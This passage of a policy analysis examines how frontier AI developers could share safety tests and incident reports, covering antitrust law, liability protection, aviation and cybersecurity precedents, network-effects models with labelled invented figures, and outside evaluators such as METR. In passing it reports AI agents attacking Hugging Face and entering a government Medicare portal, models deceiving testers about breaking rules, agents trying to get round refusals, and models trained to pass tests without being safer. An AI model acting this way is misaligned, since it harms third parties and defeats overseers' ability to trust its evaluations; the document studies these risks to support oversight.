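The delay is also hard to reconcile with Huang's claim that safety and speed go together. The two may go together over several years if serious accidents lead to harsher rules, but in the short run Meta evidently had to choose between them. Huang also has a commercial interest here, since Nvidia sells the chips developers use to train their models and a slower industry would probably buy fewer.

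### Whether each company can hire its own evaluators

NDTV Profit reports that Zuckerberg favours outside evaluators over a slowdown. If Meta can hire competent testers directly, it is reasonable to ask why the company also needs a central body.

Private evaluation has practical advantages. A company can begin at once, without waiting for competitors to agree on terms, and it shares its secrets with only one contractor. It also needs no antitrust exemption, whereas competitors that coordinate on safety may want one. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has said he is "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, according to Fladgate.

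Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now speaks for xAI) opposed the body Hassabis proposed in July. They have since signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, and agreed as signatories to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Their opposition to the July proposal therefore cannot be explained as opposition to all outside scrutiny, though whether they hire the auditors will be better evidence of their position than the promise.

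Even if every company hires a good auditor, safety testing is not fully shared. Different auditors may run different tests with different access, so nobody can compare one company's results with another's. And if an auditor finds that Meta's agents try to get round a refused request, Google won't learn of it unless someone passes the finding on.

The plan for the Standards Authority contains a possible compromise, although its designers may not have intended one. The Authority would accredit auditors, so a company could choose its own evaluator from an approved list, and every approved evaluator could follow the same minimum tests and report findings in the same form. That would preserve most of what Zuckerberg wants while making the results comparable. He could still reasonably ask who decides which auditors are approved.

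### Whether the body would give power to three rivals

This was the three executives' main complaint, and the plan for the Authority partly supports it. Three companies are designing a body that would decide what counts as a frontier model, which models need testing and who is qualified to test them. Meta would be outside it at first but could later come under standards that others had written. One of the possible scientific advisers sits on the board of the foundation connected to OpenAI.

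Developers that write a test will tend to choose one they already know how to run, so rules can favour the developers that write them even when they act in good faith. A demanding standard is also harder for a small developer to meet than for Google. A standard might also require developers to monitor how people use a model and withdraw it after an incident, which is impossible with an open model once people have downloaded copies. According to 李, some people in the industry fear that the Authority would become a barrier to entry for these developers.

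Yet Meta already works with the same three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in the Frontier Model Forum. It has been a member since 2024 and is party to the information-sharing agreement. The Forum's *Membership* criteria require each firm to show that it supports third-party evaluations and that its safety reviews may delay or suspend a model's release. Meta evidently does not object to working with these companies, but in the Forum it has its own seat, and each company decides for itself whether to delay a model.

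The complaint also applies more to the Authority than to the proposal the three executives reportedly helped defeat. Hassabis called for a US-led body, and according to Stan the companies first wanted federal oversight. Government supervision could have stopped the leading labs from writing rules for their own benefit, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission can reject a rule from FINRA. By opposing the federal version, Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang may have helped create a body over which their competitors have more control.

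This may still be the better outcome for Meta, because a private body cannot compel it to do anything. Meta can ignore the Authority's standards unless someone else makes them a condition of something it needs. But the White House asked the three companies to settle on standards before the government went further, which suggests that officials might later adopt what the companies produce. If they do, Meta will have missed its chance to influence the standards.

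### Refusing to share, or refusing to be controlled

Musk's position is the most useful for telling these motives apart. He reportedly opposed Hassabis's body, but he has proposed that competing labs test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate. He endorsed the call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the industry to slow down. His company has a testing agreement with CAISI and signed the safety chapter of the EU code. These actions fit much better with a refusal to let OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run the testing than with a general refusal of outside testing.

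Reciprocal testing suits someone with that worry because every participant is both tester and tested. If OpenAI treats xAI's model unfairly, xAI can retaliate when it tests OpenAI's. Less generously, Musk's proposal may simply be good for xAI, because a company that is behind in some area can learn more from examining the leaders' unreleased models than they can learn from examining its own. The proposal has also required nothing further of him so far, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models.

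Musk's proposal would be hard to run on a large scale, since the eight companies in the table would need 28 separate agreements. It might work best among the three or four companies with the most capable models, or as a check on a common evaluator that some of them distrust.

Concern about control by rivals does not explain Meta's record nearly as well. Meta refused the European Commission's code even though the Commission is not a competitor. The terms Meta has accepted in the Forum and the Accord let it make the final decision about its models. It has rejected terms that would have given an outsider some say over them or, in the case of the EU code, tied it to a public authority's reading of the law. Meta therefore seems to resist outside authority whether or not a rival holds it.

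That conclusion rests on very few cases, and each has another possible explanation. Meta rejected the EU code as a whole, so it may have objected more to the copyright chapter than to the safety one. There is even less evidence about Nvidia. It stayed out of the Forum and its chief executive spoke against regulation, but it signed the Accord and sent an executive to the launch of King Charles's principles. The Accord and the principles require less of a company than Hassabis's body would have.

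The previous section's example, in which all the numbers are invented, helps show how much rivals' control of the scheme might matter. Joining costs the large developer $100 million a year, of which $30 million is know-how lost to rivals. If a government institute ran the scheme and kept each member's commercial secrets from the others, the cost would fall to $70 million. The developer would still gain only $20 million from what it learned, and it would still bear the largest cost, which is disclosure. Its loss would shrink from $80 million to $50 million, so it would still refuse to join.

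The example leaves out a cost that seems to have worried the three executives more than lost know-how. Rivals who can influence when a developer may release a model can cost it sales, even if they learn nothing from the tests. These lost sales would come on top of the $100 million, and they would be largest in a scheme with real power over releases. The designer of such a scheme therefore has the most reason to give large outsiders a vote on its rules.

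The companies behind the Standards Authority could test fairly easily whether the complaint is sincere by offering Meta and xAI equal votes on the group that defines a frontier model and accredits auditors, before that group has decided anything. Acceptance would suggest that control was the main obstacle. Refusal would suggest that they object to disclosure, testing costs or outside authority in general, which a committee seat would not resolve. A smaller test may come from the Forum, which said in February that it intended to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. xAI is an obvious candidate, and it would be sharing information with rivals without giving them power over its releases.

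## Reducing the legal and commercial risks of taking part

A vote on a scheme's rules may reassure developers that fear control by their rivals, but it doesn't address their lawyers' concerns about antitrust suits, damages claims or leaked trade secrets. There are remedies for all of these, but most either disadvantage the public or make the information members share less useful.

### Antitrust: sharing results and agreeing on pace

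Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, without considering any benefits. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm.

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that most safety collaborations would probably survive a legal challenge. The hard case is a coordinated pause, in which developers tell each other when a model fails a safety threshold and all stop until someone fixes the problem. A court could easily see that as competitors agreeing to restrict output, which the Sherman Act was written partly to prevent.

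Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* makes a similar distinction based on the subject of the information. In 2014, the US antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical data on cyber threats, and incident reports, model vulnerabilities and defensive techniques resemble that data. Release dates, spending on training and the pace of development are much closer to what competitors are not allowed to agree on.

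Shared testing can unintentionally cross this line. Rivals who learn that an unreleased model has failed a test also learn what the model can do and that its release may be delayed. A scheme can limit the problem by giving the full result only to the evaluator and the developer concerned, and sending the other members a description of the fault without the release plans. Each developer then decides alone whether to delay its release. However, members cannot promise to wait for one another, so a careful developer may still lose sales to a hasty one.

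The public dispute over antitrust has mostly been about how soon the companies can start working together. In his essay of 12 September 2026 calling for a slowdown, Dario Amodei wrote that the government did not have to join the companies' talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company saw no need for a waiver to coordinate with Anthropic and Google on safety and cited airlines as a precedent, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

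Amodei and Lehane may both be right, because a waiver matters much more for an agreement to slow down than for an exchange of test results. But by October, AI companies had gone beyond narrow requests and asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission's chairman, is suspicious of requests for antitrust exemptions because he thinks companies that also ask for new regulation want barriers against new competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, made much the same complaint. Their worry is reasonable, but it applies mainly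 to agreements on the pace of development and to schemes that shut out non-members, which raise their own antitrust problem.

Other officials think existing law is enough. Mondaq quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet with any frontier laboratory that had a concern. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, although many wanted guidance from the agencies.

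One of those experts cautioned that a good safety motive may not be enough to justify an agreement that harms competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The expert reads the case as arguably preventing courts from weighing harm to competition against other kinds of benefit. A testing scheme carries less legal risk than the engineers' ban because it need not suppress competition.

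Developers have four main ways to reduce the remaining uncertainty:

| Remedy | What a developer gets | Price or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | A general statement of what the agencies will accept, which they can update quickly | Private parties and states can still sue |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's view of one specific proposal | Takes more work, and covers only that proposal |
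| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule-of-reason treatment, and actual instead of triple damages | Does not cover agreements that restrict output |
| New exemption | Protection from antitrust claims on the subjects Congress lists | Needs legislation, and may shelter harmful agreements |

The gap in the first row is real. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) notes that by 3 October the court had not certified the case, *Buist v Anthropic*, as a class action. Even so, the case shows how quickly public statements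 about pace can lead to a lawsuit, and a testing scheme should avoid such statements entirely.

A business review letter and the existing research statute look like enough for testing and reporting alone. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrower exemption than the one the companies sought. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take their data. Claims Journal reported in September that the proposal had become part of an annual defence bill.

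### Lawsuits: protecting the report but not the harm

Limited-use protection bars anyone from using the information in an incident report for other purposes, such as suing or prosecuting the company that filed it. The incident itself remains open to legal action. If an AI agent damages a hospital's records, the hospital can still sue the developer, obtain its logs through the court and question its engineers, but it can't use the incident report as evidence against the developer.

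Giving developers immunity for harm they report would go much further. It would also undercut Zuckerberg's case for leaving safety to each company, which relies partly on the threat of "significant" liability, according to MyJoyOnline. A developer that could escape liability by reporting an accident would have less reason to be careful, and the victims would bear the losses. Reporting a recurring fault each time might even be cheaper for the developer than fixing it.

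The rule is hardest to draft for evidence that investigators would never have found without the report. In the Australian Medicare case, the government learned of the intrusion from OpenAI's email. If limited-use protection covered everything the email led to, including the portal's own logs, it would in effect give developers immunity for any incident that only they had noticed. If it covered only the text of the email, OpenAI's lawyers might see little point in it. A workable compromise is to protect the report and any statements made while explaining it, but let courts and regulators use records that existed before the report. The scheme should require members to keep those records.

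Another drawback of protection is that some true and relevant information never reaches a court. A regulator should still be able to use reports to improve its general rules, because barring this use would defeat much of the purpose of reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting systems partly because they help existing authorities respond to new risks and find gaps in their powers.

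Test results raise a harder problem than incident reports because they arrive before any harm. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, quotes Elon Musk as saying that liability "would be enormous" if a laboratory released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. Ehsan argues that this makes voluntary testing unstable, since a developer that stays out avoids a record of any warning.

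Permanent protection for test results would remove that deterrent, but it would also help a company that ignored a serious warning. The scheme could instead protect a finding for a fixed period, say 90 days, while the developer investigates and repairs the fault. The protection would end early if the developer released the model without responding to the finding. This would leave careful companies with little to fear from a test without rewarding careless ones for taking it.

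The people who run the tests need protection too. Bommasani and colleagues favour safe harbours, rules that shield outside evaluators from legal action for good-faith work. Without such rules, an evaluator that finds a serious fault may hesitate to press the developer about it for fear of being sued.

### What aviation protects and excludes

Aviation is the best-known example of limited-use protection. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain about six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to pass the warning to other airlines.

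The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. It soon handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, because people would be more willing to report to a body that could not punish them. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send it reports, and its analysts remove details that identify people before adding each report to the database.

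Federal regulations prohibit the FAA from using reports made to NASA in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes, which the programme excludes. When the FAA discovers a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it also waives the penalty if the person had reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver covers only inadvertent violations that do not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and that are the person's first in five years.

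These programmes mostly protect individuals, but the FAA has a similar one for companies. An airline can avoid a fine if it discloses an inadvertent violation before the FAA learns of it, stops it immediately and puts a lasting fix in place. This is a closer model for AI developers because a company must fix the problem as well as report it to be protected.

NASA has received more than two million reports, recently about 100,000 a year. These figures show that people will report their own mistakes in large numbers under such terms, but not how much of the reporting is due to the protection. Air traffic has grown since 1976, and filing has become easier. The waiver also encourages pilots to report mistakes they expect the FAA to notice anyway, and nobody knows how many events go unreported.

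Under a ten-day deadline like NASA's, OpenAI would have lost the benefit in the Medicare case, because its delay was at least 29 days. AI schemes also need their own test of what is inadvertent, since OpenAI presumably did not intend its agent to enter the portal. A better test would be whether the company knew of the risk and failed to act. Aviation's promises leave one large gap for AI companies, because they restrain the regulator but do not stop victims from suing.

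### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, a US law, closes more of that gap. It protects companies from civil liability when they voluntarily share cyber threat indicators or defensive measures with the government or each other, and it exempts that sharing from antitrust law. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) reports that the Act preserves the confidentiality of a company's communications with its lawyers and of commercial information it gives the government. The Act also overrides conflicting state laws. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* lists limits on how regulators can use the shared information, which makes the Act a form of limited-use protection.

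In return, the company must remove any information it knows to be personal and not directly related to the threat before sharing. Biometric Update's *Will Congress reaffirm US cyber threat sharing framework before it’s too late?* cites a law firm's view that this is among the hardest requirements to meet.

Limited evidence suggests that the Act increased sharing. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that policies under the Act had "positively contributed" to sharing, according to Biometric Update. But Automated Indicator Sharing, the government service discussed earlier, lost about half its participants in a year while the protections were still in force. Participants evidently leave a scheme that is not useful enough to them, even when they have legal protection.

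The Act lapsed during the government shutdown of autumn 2025, apparently with limited effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. This is only weak evidence that the protections matter less than industry claims, because the lapse was short and many companies probably expected Congress to renew the law, as it later did retroactively. A permanent repeal could have a much larger effect.

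The Act lapsed again early in 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that it is now in force until 11 December 2026. The defence bill passed by the House of Representatives would extend it through 2035, but in early November the Senate had not begun to debate its own version. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up a long-term renewal over concerns about free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Companies are unlikely to build a reporting system around protections that may disappear every few months, so an AI scheme would need a longer guarantee. At a minimum, reports filed while the law is in force should stay protected after it expires.

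The Act would also cover only part of what an AI scheme collects. The security hole in the Medicare portal could plausibly count as a cyber threat indicator, but a finding that a model lies to its testers probably could not. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers relevant research shared between laboratories, but considers the point uncertain and so recommends an explicit exemption for risks from frontier models.

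### Trade secrets: neutral bodies and data retention

Even with antitrust exemptions and limited-use rules, a rival can learn something valuable from what a developer shares. For incident reports, the usual remedy is a neutral body that receives the full report, removes whatever identifies the developer and sends the lesson to the other members. The body might leave out the model's name, its training method and the customer involved, but keep the task, the tools the agent had and the safeguard that failed.

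Anonymous reporting works less well in AI than in aviation. A report from one pilot among hundreds of thousands is hard to trace, but a scheme for frontier models may have fewer than ten members, and rivals could often guess the source from the model's abilities. To hide the source, the neutral body can wait and combine several similar reports into one, but a warning that arrives three months late may be useless. For urgent faults, it makes sense to send a short technical warning at once and the fuller account later. The body must also have no products of its own, and it needs very good security because it would hold records of every member's failures in one place.

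The main commercial fear about shared testing is distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. A tester collects thousands of these answers, so requiring it to delete them once testing ends reduces the risk.

If the transcripts are deleted, nobody can check a disputed finding. A neutral body could hold a sealed copy for a limited time and open it only in a dispute. The ban should also bind the developer whose model is under test. That developer can see the tester's questions in its own logs, and if it trains on them, its next model may pass the test without being any safer.

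### OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic put some of these ideas into practice by running their own safety tests on each other's publicly released models. They tested the models through the programming interface, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both then published their results.

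Mint reported that Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken a rule, and that OpenAI's were more likely to help with requests that could cause real harm. The second finding applied mainly to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and much less to o3. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered far more but also made more mistakes.

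The exercise showed that two close competitors could test each other and publish unflattering results. It was less useful for ranking them, because each company chose its own tests and knew its own models far better than its rival's. It also left out unreleased models. Felstead suggests the companies may have feared scrutiny from regulators, although protecting trade secrets would explain leaving them out just as well.

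The companies later discussed putting the exercise under a legally binding agreement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, published on 21 September 2026. Each would have had access to the other's commercial models through the programming interface, and neither would have kept the other's data. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* reported that the proposal excluded unreleased models.

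Accounts differ on what happened next. Mint described the negotiations as continuing, and Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, wrote that nobody had presented the agreement as complete. But SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a Korean summary of The Information's story, places the lawyers' work early in 2026. Its source did not know whether the companies had completed the deal before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and both companies declined to comment. Ehsan says they abandoned it for unknown reasons, but he relies on a podcast's summary of the reporting. None of these accounts, the latest from 24 September, reports that the companies signed the agreement, so it is safest to treat it as unsigned.

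The terms show what a developer can give up to make testing acceptable. Giving testers access only to commercial models protects plans for future products, and deleting the data makes distillation harder. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased model, and the model that entered the Medicare portal was never meant for release. The proposed agreement would have covered neither model. A better compromise might be for rivals to test released models while a neutral evaluator, possibly one embedded in the company as Amodei has proposed, examines the internal ones.

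### What protection does to the invented example

In the example from earlier sections, whose numbers are all invented, joining costs the large developer $100 million a year. Suppose that limited-use protection cuts its disclosure cost from $60 million to $25 million, and that de-identified reports and limits on data retention cut its loss of know-how from $30 million to $10 million. Testing and delay still cost $10 million, so the total falls to $45 million. The same protections cut each small developer's costs from $12 million to $6 million.

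| Invented figures, $ million a year | Learning | Costs after protection | Net gain | Net gain before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer, with all nine in | 20 | 45 | −25 | −80 |
| Each small developer, with all nine in | 19 | 6 | +13 | +7 |
| Each small developer, with the large one out | 7 | 6 | +1 | −5 |

The large developer still declines to take part. It would gain only if its costs fell below 20, and testing and delay alone account for 10. Even if perfect legal protection eliminated the disclosure cost, other costs of 20 would leave the developer at break-even.

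The small developers' position changes more. They can now gain from a scheme without the large developer, but only if all eight of them take part. If one leaves, what each of the other seven learns is worth 6, which only equals the cost of taking part.

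## How smaller developers change a large developer's choice

Small developers that can gain from a scheme of their own might start one and hope that the large developer follows. Whether it does depends partly on network effects, meaning that the value of membership to each company changes with who else has joined. For example, each new member of a reporting scheme adds incidents that the others can learn from.

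Network effects can also destroy a scheme. When one company leaves, the remaining members have less to learn from the scheme, which may persuade another to leave. A scheme that companies expect to fail may never attract its first members. Economists call it "tipping" when network effects push a whole market towards a single network or technology, as the survey *Network Effects* explains. Similarly, a safety scheme can end up with either every company as a member or none.

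### Why a large network may refuse to connect

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) models competing products that become more valuable as more people use them. A customer will pay up to r + v(y), where r is the product's value to that customer without any network and v(y) is the value added by a network of y users. If two firms make their products compatible, y includes the customers of both; otherwise, it includes only the customers of the firm selling the product.

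Full compatibility makes the products more valuable, so firms sell more in total. But it removes the larger firm's advantage, because its rival's customers now belong to the same network. In the two-firm model, sales are equal after the firms connect, so the larger firm loses market share. Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility even when society would benefit, while firms with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes even when it would leave society worse off.

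The largest firm can veto a common standard, which needs every firm's consent, but any one firm can build an adapter on its own. In the 1960s, for example, Honeywell wrote a program that let its computers run software made for IBM's. Payments can also overcome a veto if the small firm gains enough from connecting to compensate the large one.

Crémer, Rey and Tirole (1999), in *Connectivity in the Commercial Internet*, applied this model to backbones, the long-distance networks that carry internet traffic. Two backbones have existing customers who cannot leave, and they compete for new ones. The quality of backbone i's service is:

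**sᵢ = v × [(βᵢ + qᵢ) + θ(βⱼ + qⱼ)]**

Here β is the number of existing customers a backbone has, q is the number of new ones, and v is how much customers care about reaching other people. θ is the quality of the connection between the two networks, from 0 (no connection) to 1 (perfect). The less willing backbone determines θ, because each backbone chooses a quality and the lower choice applies.

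A worse connection makes both services less attractive, but it hurts the small backbone more because its customers rely more on reaching the other network. The large backbone can therefore gain from a worse connection, as an example with invented values shows. Suppose there are as many existing customers as potential new ones, the large backbone has 60% of the existing customers, v is 0.4, and serving a new customer costs 0.6. With a perfect connection, each backbone signs up 44 of every 100 potential customers. With no connection, the large one signs up 47 and the small one 7. If the large backbone had only 55% of existing customers, it would sign up 37 without a connection, so it would rather connect.

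If four backbones are the same size, none gains by cutting off another, because it would fall behind the remaining two. If two of them merge and hold half the market, the merged firm can gain by cutting off one rival while staying connected to the other, but not by cutting off both. In the version published in 2000, Crémer and colleagues report that their main results hold even if customers can subscribe to several backbones.

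The three economists had advised GTE, another large backbone company, on the merger of its rivals WorldCom and MCI, which may have influenced their choice of question. Other economists disagree. In the abstract of *Economides, on the Internet Backbone* (2005), Economides argued that open protocols, easy entry and customers with several connections make it very unlikely that a backbone would profit from cutting off its rivals. Vanberg, in *Network Externalities and Interconnection Incentives* (2005), also doubts that network effects give the largest firm this kind of power. But in a survey of the research, Farrell and Klemperer conclude that firms probably choose incompatibility too often and that it is especially profitable for dominant firms.

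### Where safety data resembles a network

AI developers most resemble internet backbones in needing each other's consent. Two developers can test each other's models only as deeply as the less willing one allows, just as the less willing backbone sets the quality of a connection. Size also has a similar effect, because the largest developer has the least to learn from the rest. The result for four equal backbones suggests that sharing is easier among companies of similar size than between a leader and much smaller rivals.

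However, the large backbone refuses to connect because refusing wins it customers, whereas hardly anyone chooses an AI model because its developer has read more incident reports than its competitors have. A large developer is more likely to refuse because of the burdens of joining. This makes the problem easier to solve, because legal protection can reduce those burdens but would do little to persuade a company that refused in order to weaken its rivals.

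In Katz and Shapiro's model, firms that connect usually take sales from firms left outside, as long as the market was not already too big. Small firms can therefore put pressure on a large one by connecting without it. A safety scheme takes sales from the large developer only if customers reward membership, so smaller developers have a harder time pressuring it this way.

The distinction between a standard and an adapter also applies here. Small developers can pool their tests of a large developer's released model without its help if its terms of use allow this, much as Honeywell did not need IBM's cooperation. But they still need its consent to obtain its incident logs or unreleased models, the material that would have revealed the Medicare intrusion.

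### How many small developers a scheme needs

The numbers in the running example are all invented. If the large developer stays out, a small member gets information worth $1 million a year from each of the other small members. Taking part costs the small member $12 million a year, or $6 million with the legal and commercial protections in place.

| Small members (invented figures, $ million a year) | Each one learns | Net gain each, at a cost of 6 | Net gain each, at a cost of 12 |
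|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | +1 | −5 |
| 7 | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| 6 | 5 | −1 | −7 |
| 1 | 0 | −6 | −12 |

Even with the protections, if one member leaves, the other seven only break even. If a second leaves, the remaining six lose 1 each and have reason to leave too, so two departures can end the scheme.

Starting is just as difficult, because a company that joined first would lose 6 a year while it waited for the others. The organiser can avoid this with an agreement that takes effect only once all eight have signed. It could also promise to cover the losses of any members that remain if others leave. This would cost at most 12 a year, the combined loss when three or four members remain. If the members trust the promise, nobody needs to leave for fear that others will, and the organiser may never have to pay. But the promise can't prevent departures for other reasons, such as bankruptcy or a takeover.

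Without the protections, the eight members would need a subsidy of 40 a year to break even for as long as the large developer stayed out. A government or foundation might pay that for a year or two to get a scheme started, but it would be an expensive way to run one permanently.

In practice, small developers also differ in size. If a member with twice as many incidents as the others were to leave, each remaining member would lose 2 instead of 1. An organiser should therefore work out in advance which departures the scheme could survive. A large developer that disliked the scheme could try to end it by offering two members separate deals, much as the merged backbone stays connected to one rival while cutting off another.

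Joining is much safer for the small developers if the large developer also joins. Its incident reports alone are worth 12 to each of them, twice the cost of taking part, so a small developer would gain even if no other small developer joined.

### What the coalition is worth to the large developer

With the protections in place, the large developer would lose 45 a year by joining a scheme with no other members and 25 by joining one with all eight small developers. Their membership reduces the loss, but the large developer still refuses to join. Recruiting more members cannot change this, because every other developer in the example has already joined.

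With the protections in place, the small developers could afford to pay the large developer to join, which they could not do before. Each of them gains 13 with the large developer in the scheme and only 1 without it, so its membership is worth 96 to the eight together. If each paid it a little over 3 a year, that would cover its loss of 25 and leave each small member with a gain of almost 10.

In practice, each small developer would prefer the other seven to pay. The large one could hold out for much more than 25, since it knows what its membership is worth to them. Crémer and colleagues suggest that a small network might instead pay more than its share of the connection cost, which would be easier to explain to investors than a direct payment to a competitor. But the equivalent cost in the example, testing and delay, is only 10 for the large developer, so it would still be 15 short even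 if the small ones paid all of it.

### When a rival moves first

A competitor can also put pressure on a large developer by accepting scrutiny first. In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps for slowing the industry, and Anthropic committed to the first on its own. Anthropic would give outside evaluators about the same access as employees so they could examine models during training, report incidents and check whether the company follows its safety practices, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Musk's endorsement did not outline any policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes.

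Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had started work inside the company. They have office space, company computers and almost the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

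METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic has no veto, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

These terms are better than Anthropic first wanted to give. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic's other evaluators still have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the part of the company's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

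In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that six people can examine only a small part of what a frontier developer does. He recommends treating the arrangement as a pilot. Even so, it goes much further than the 2025 tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's public models.

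It is harder to say how much Anthropic's move changed OpenAI's behaviour. In mid-October, OpenAI had promised a matching step but not yet taken it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Altman also had other reasons to welcome outside evaluators, since OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months before his pledge. To match Anthropic in substance, OpenAI would have to give its evaluators similar access and publication rights.

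In November, Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* why he expects rivals to follow. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then "almost without fail" become more interested in that practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this the "Race to the Top".

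Amodei is describing his own company's strategy, and he gives no figures. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice to get hired by Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it. He also objects that a company that races to stay ahead encourages others to race on capabilities as well as safety.

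Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that the strategy is less effective for a company that is not in the lead. This limits what smaller developers can learn from the episode. Anthropic is a large developer with unusual influence over its competitors, and the same commitment from a small one might have gone unnoticed.

Evaluators inside one company do not amount to a shared scheme. METR's team at Anthropic does not share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. OpenAI will therefore learn from the team's findings only if METR publishes them or Anthropic passes them on. But if several developers gave METR the same access and publication rights, they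 would have a common outside evaluator without negotiating a joint agreement.

### Pressure from employees

Frontier developers compete hard for a small number of researchers, so a developer that stays out of a scheme can lose researchers as part of the penalty. In the invented example, the large developer would gain by joining only if staying out cost it more than $25 million a year in lost staff, customers and reputation.

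"Pacing the Frontier", a public statement from the summer of 2026, is the clearest sign of what employees want. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A copy of the signatory list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), had 1,134 names on 28 July. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, later put the number at about 1,337 in his newsletter. He writes that the signatories include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and chief scientists and co-founders of the first three companies or their parent.

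This is a large number for such a specialised industry, and the support at Meta is notable because its chief executive opposes a central safety body. But the statement asks a government for help. It does not ask employers to join a testing scheme or report incidents, and signing it did not commit anyone to resign if nothing happened. Nearly a quarter of the signatories on the July list were anonymous, which suggests that some were uneasy about how their employers would react, although they may have had other reasons.

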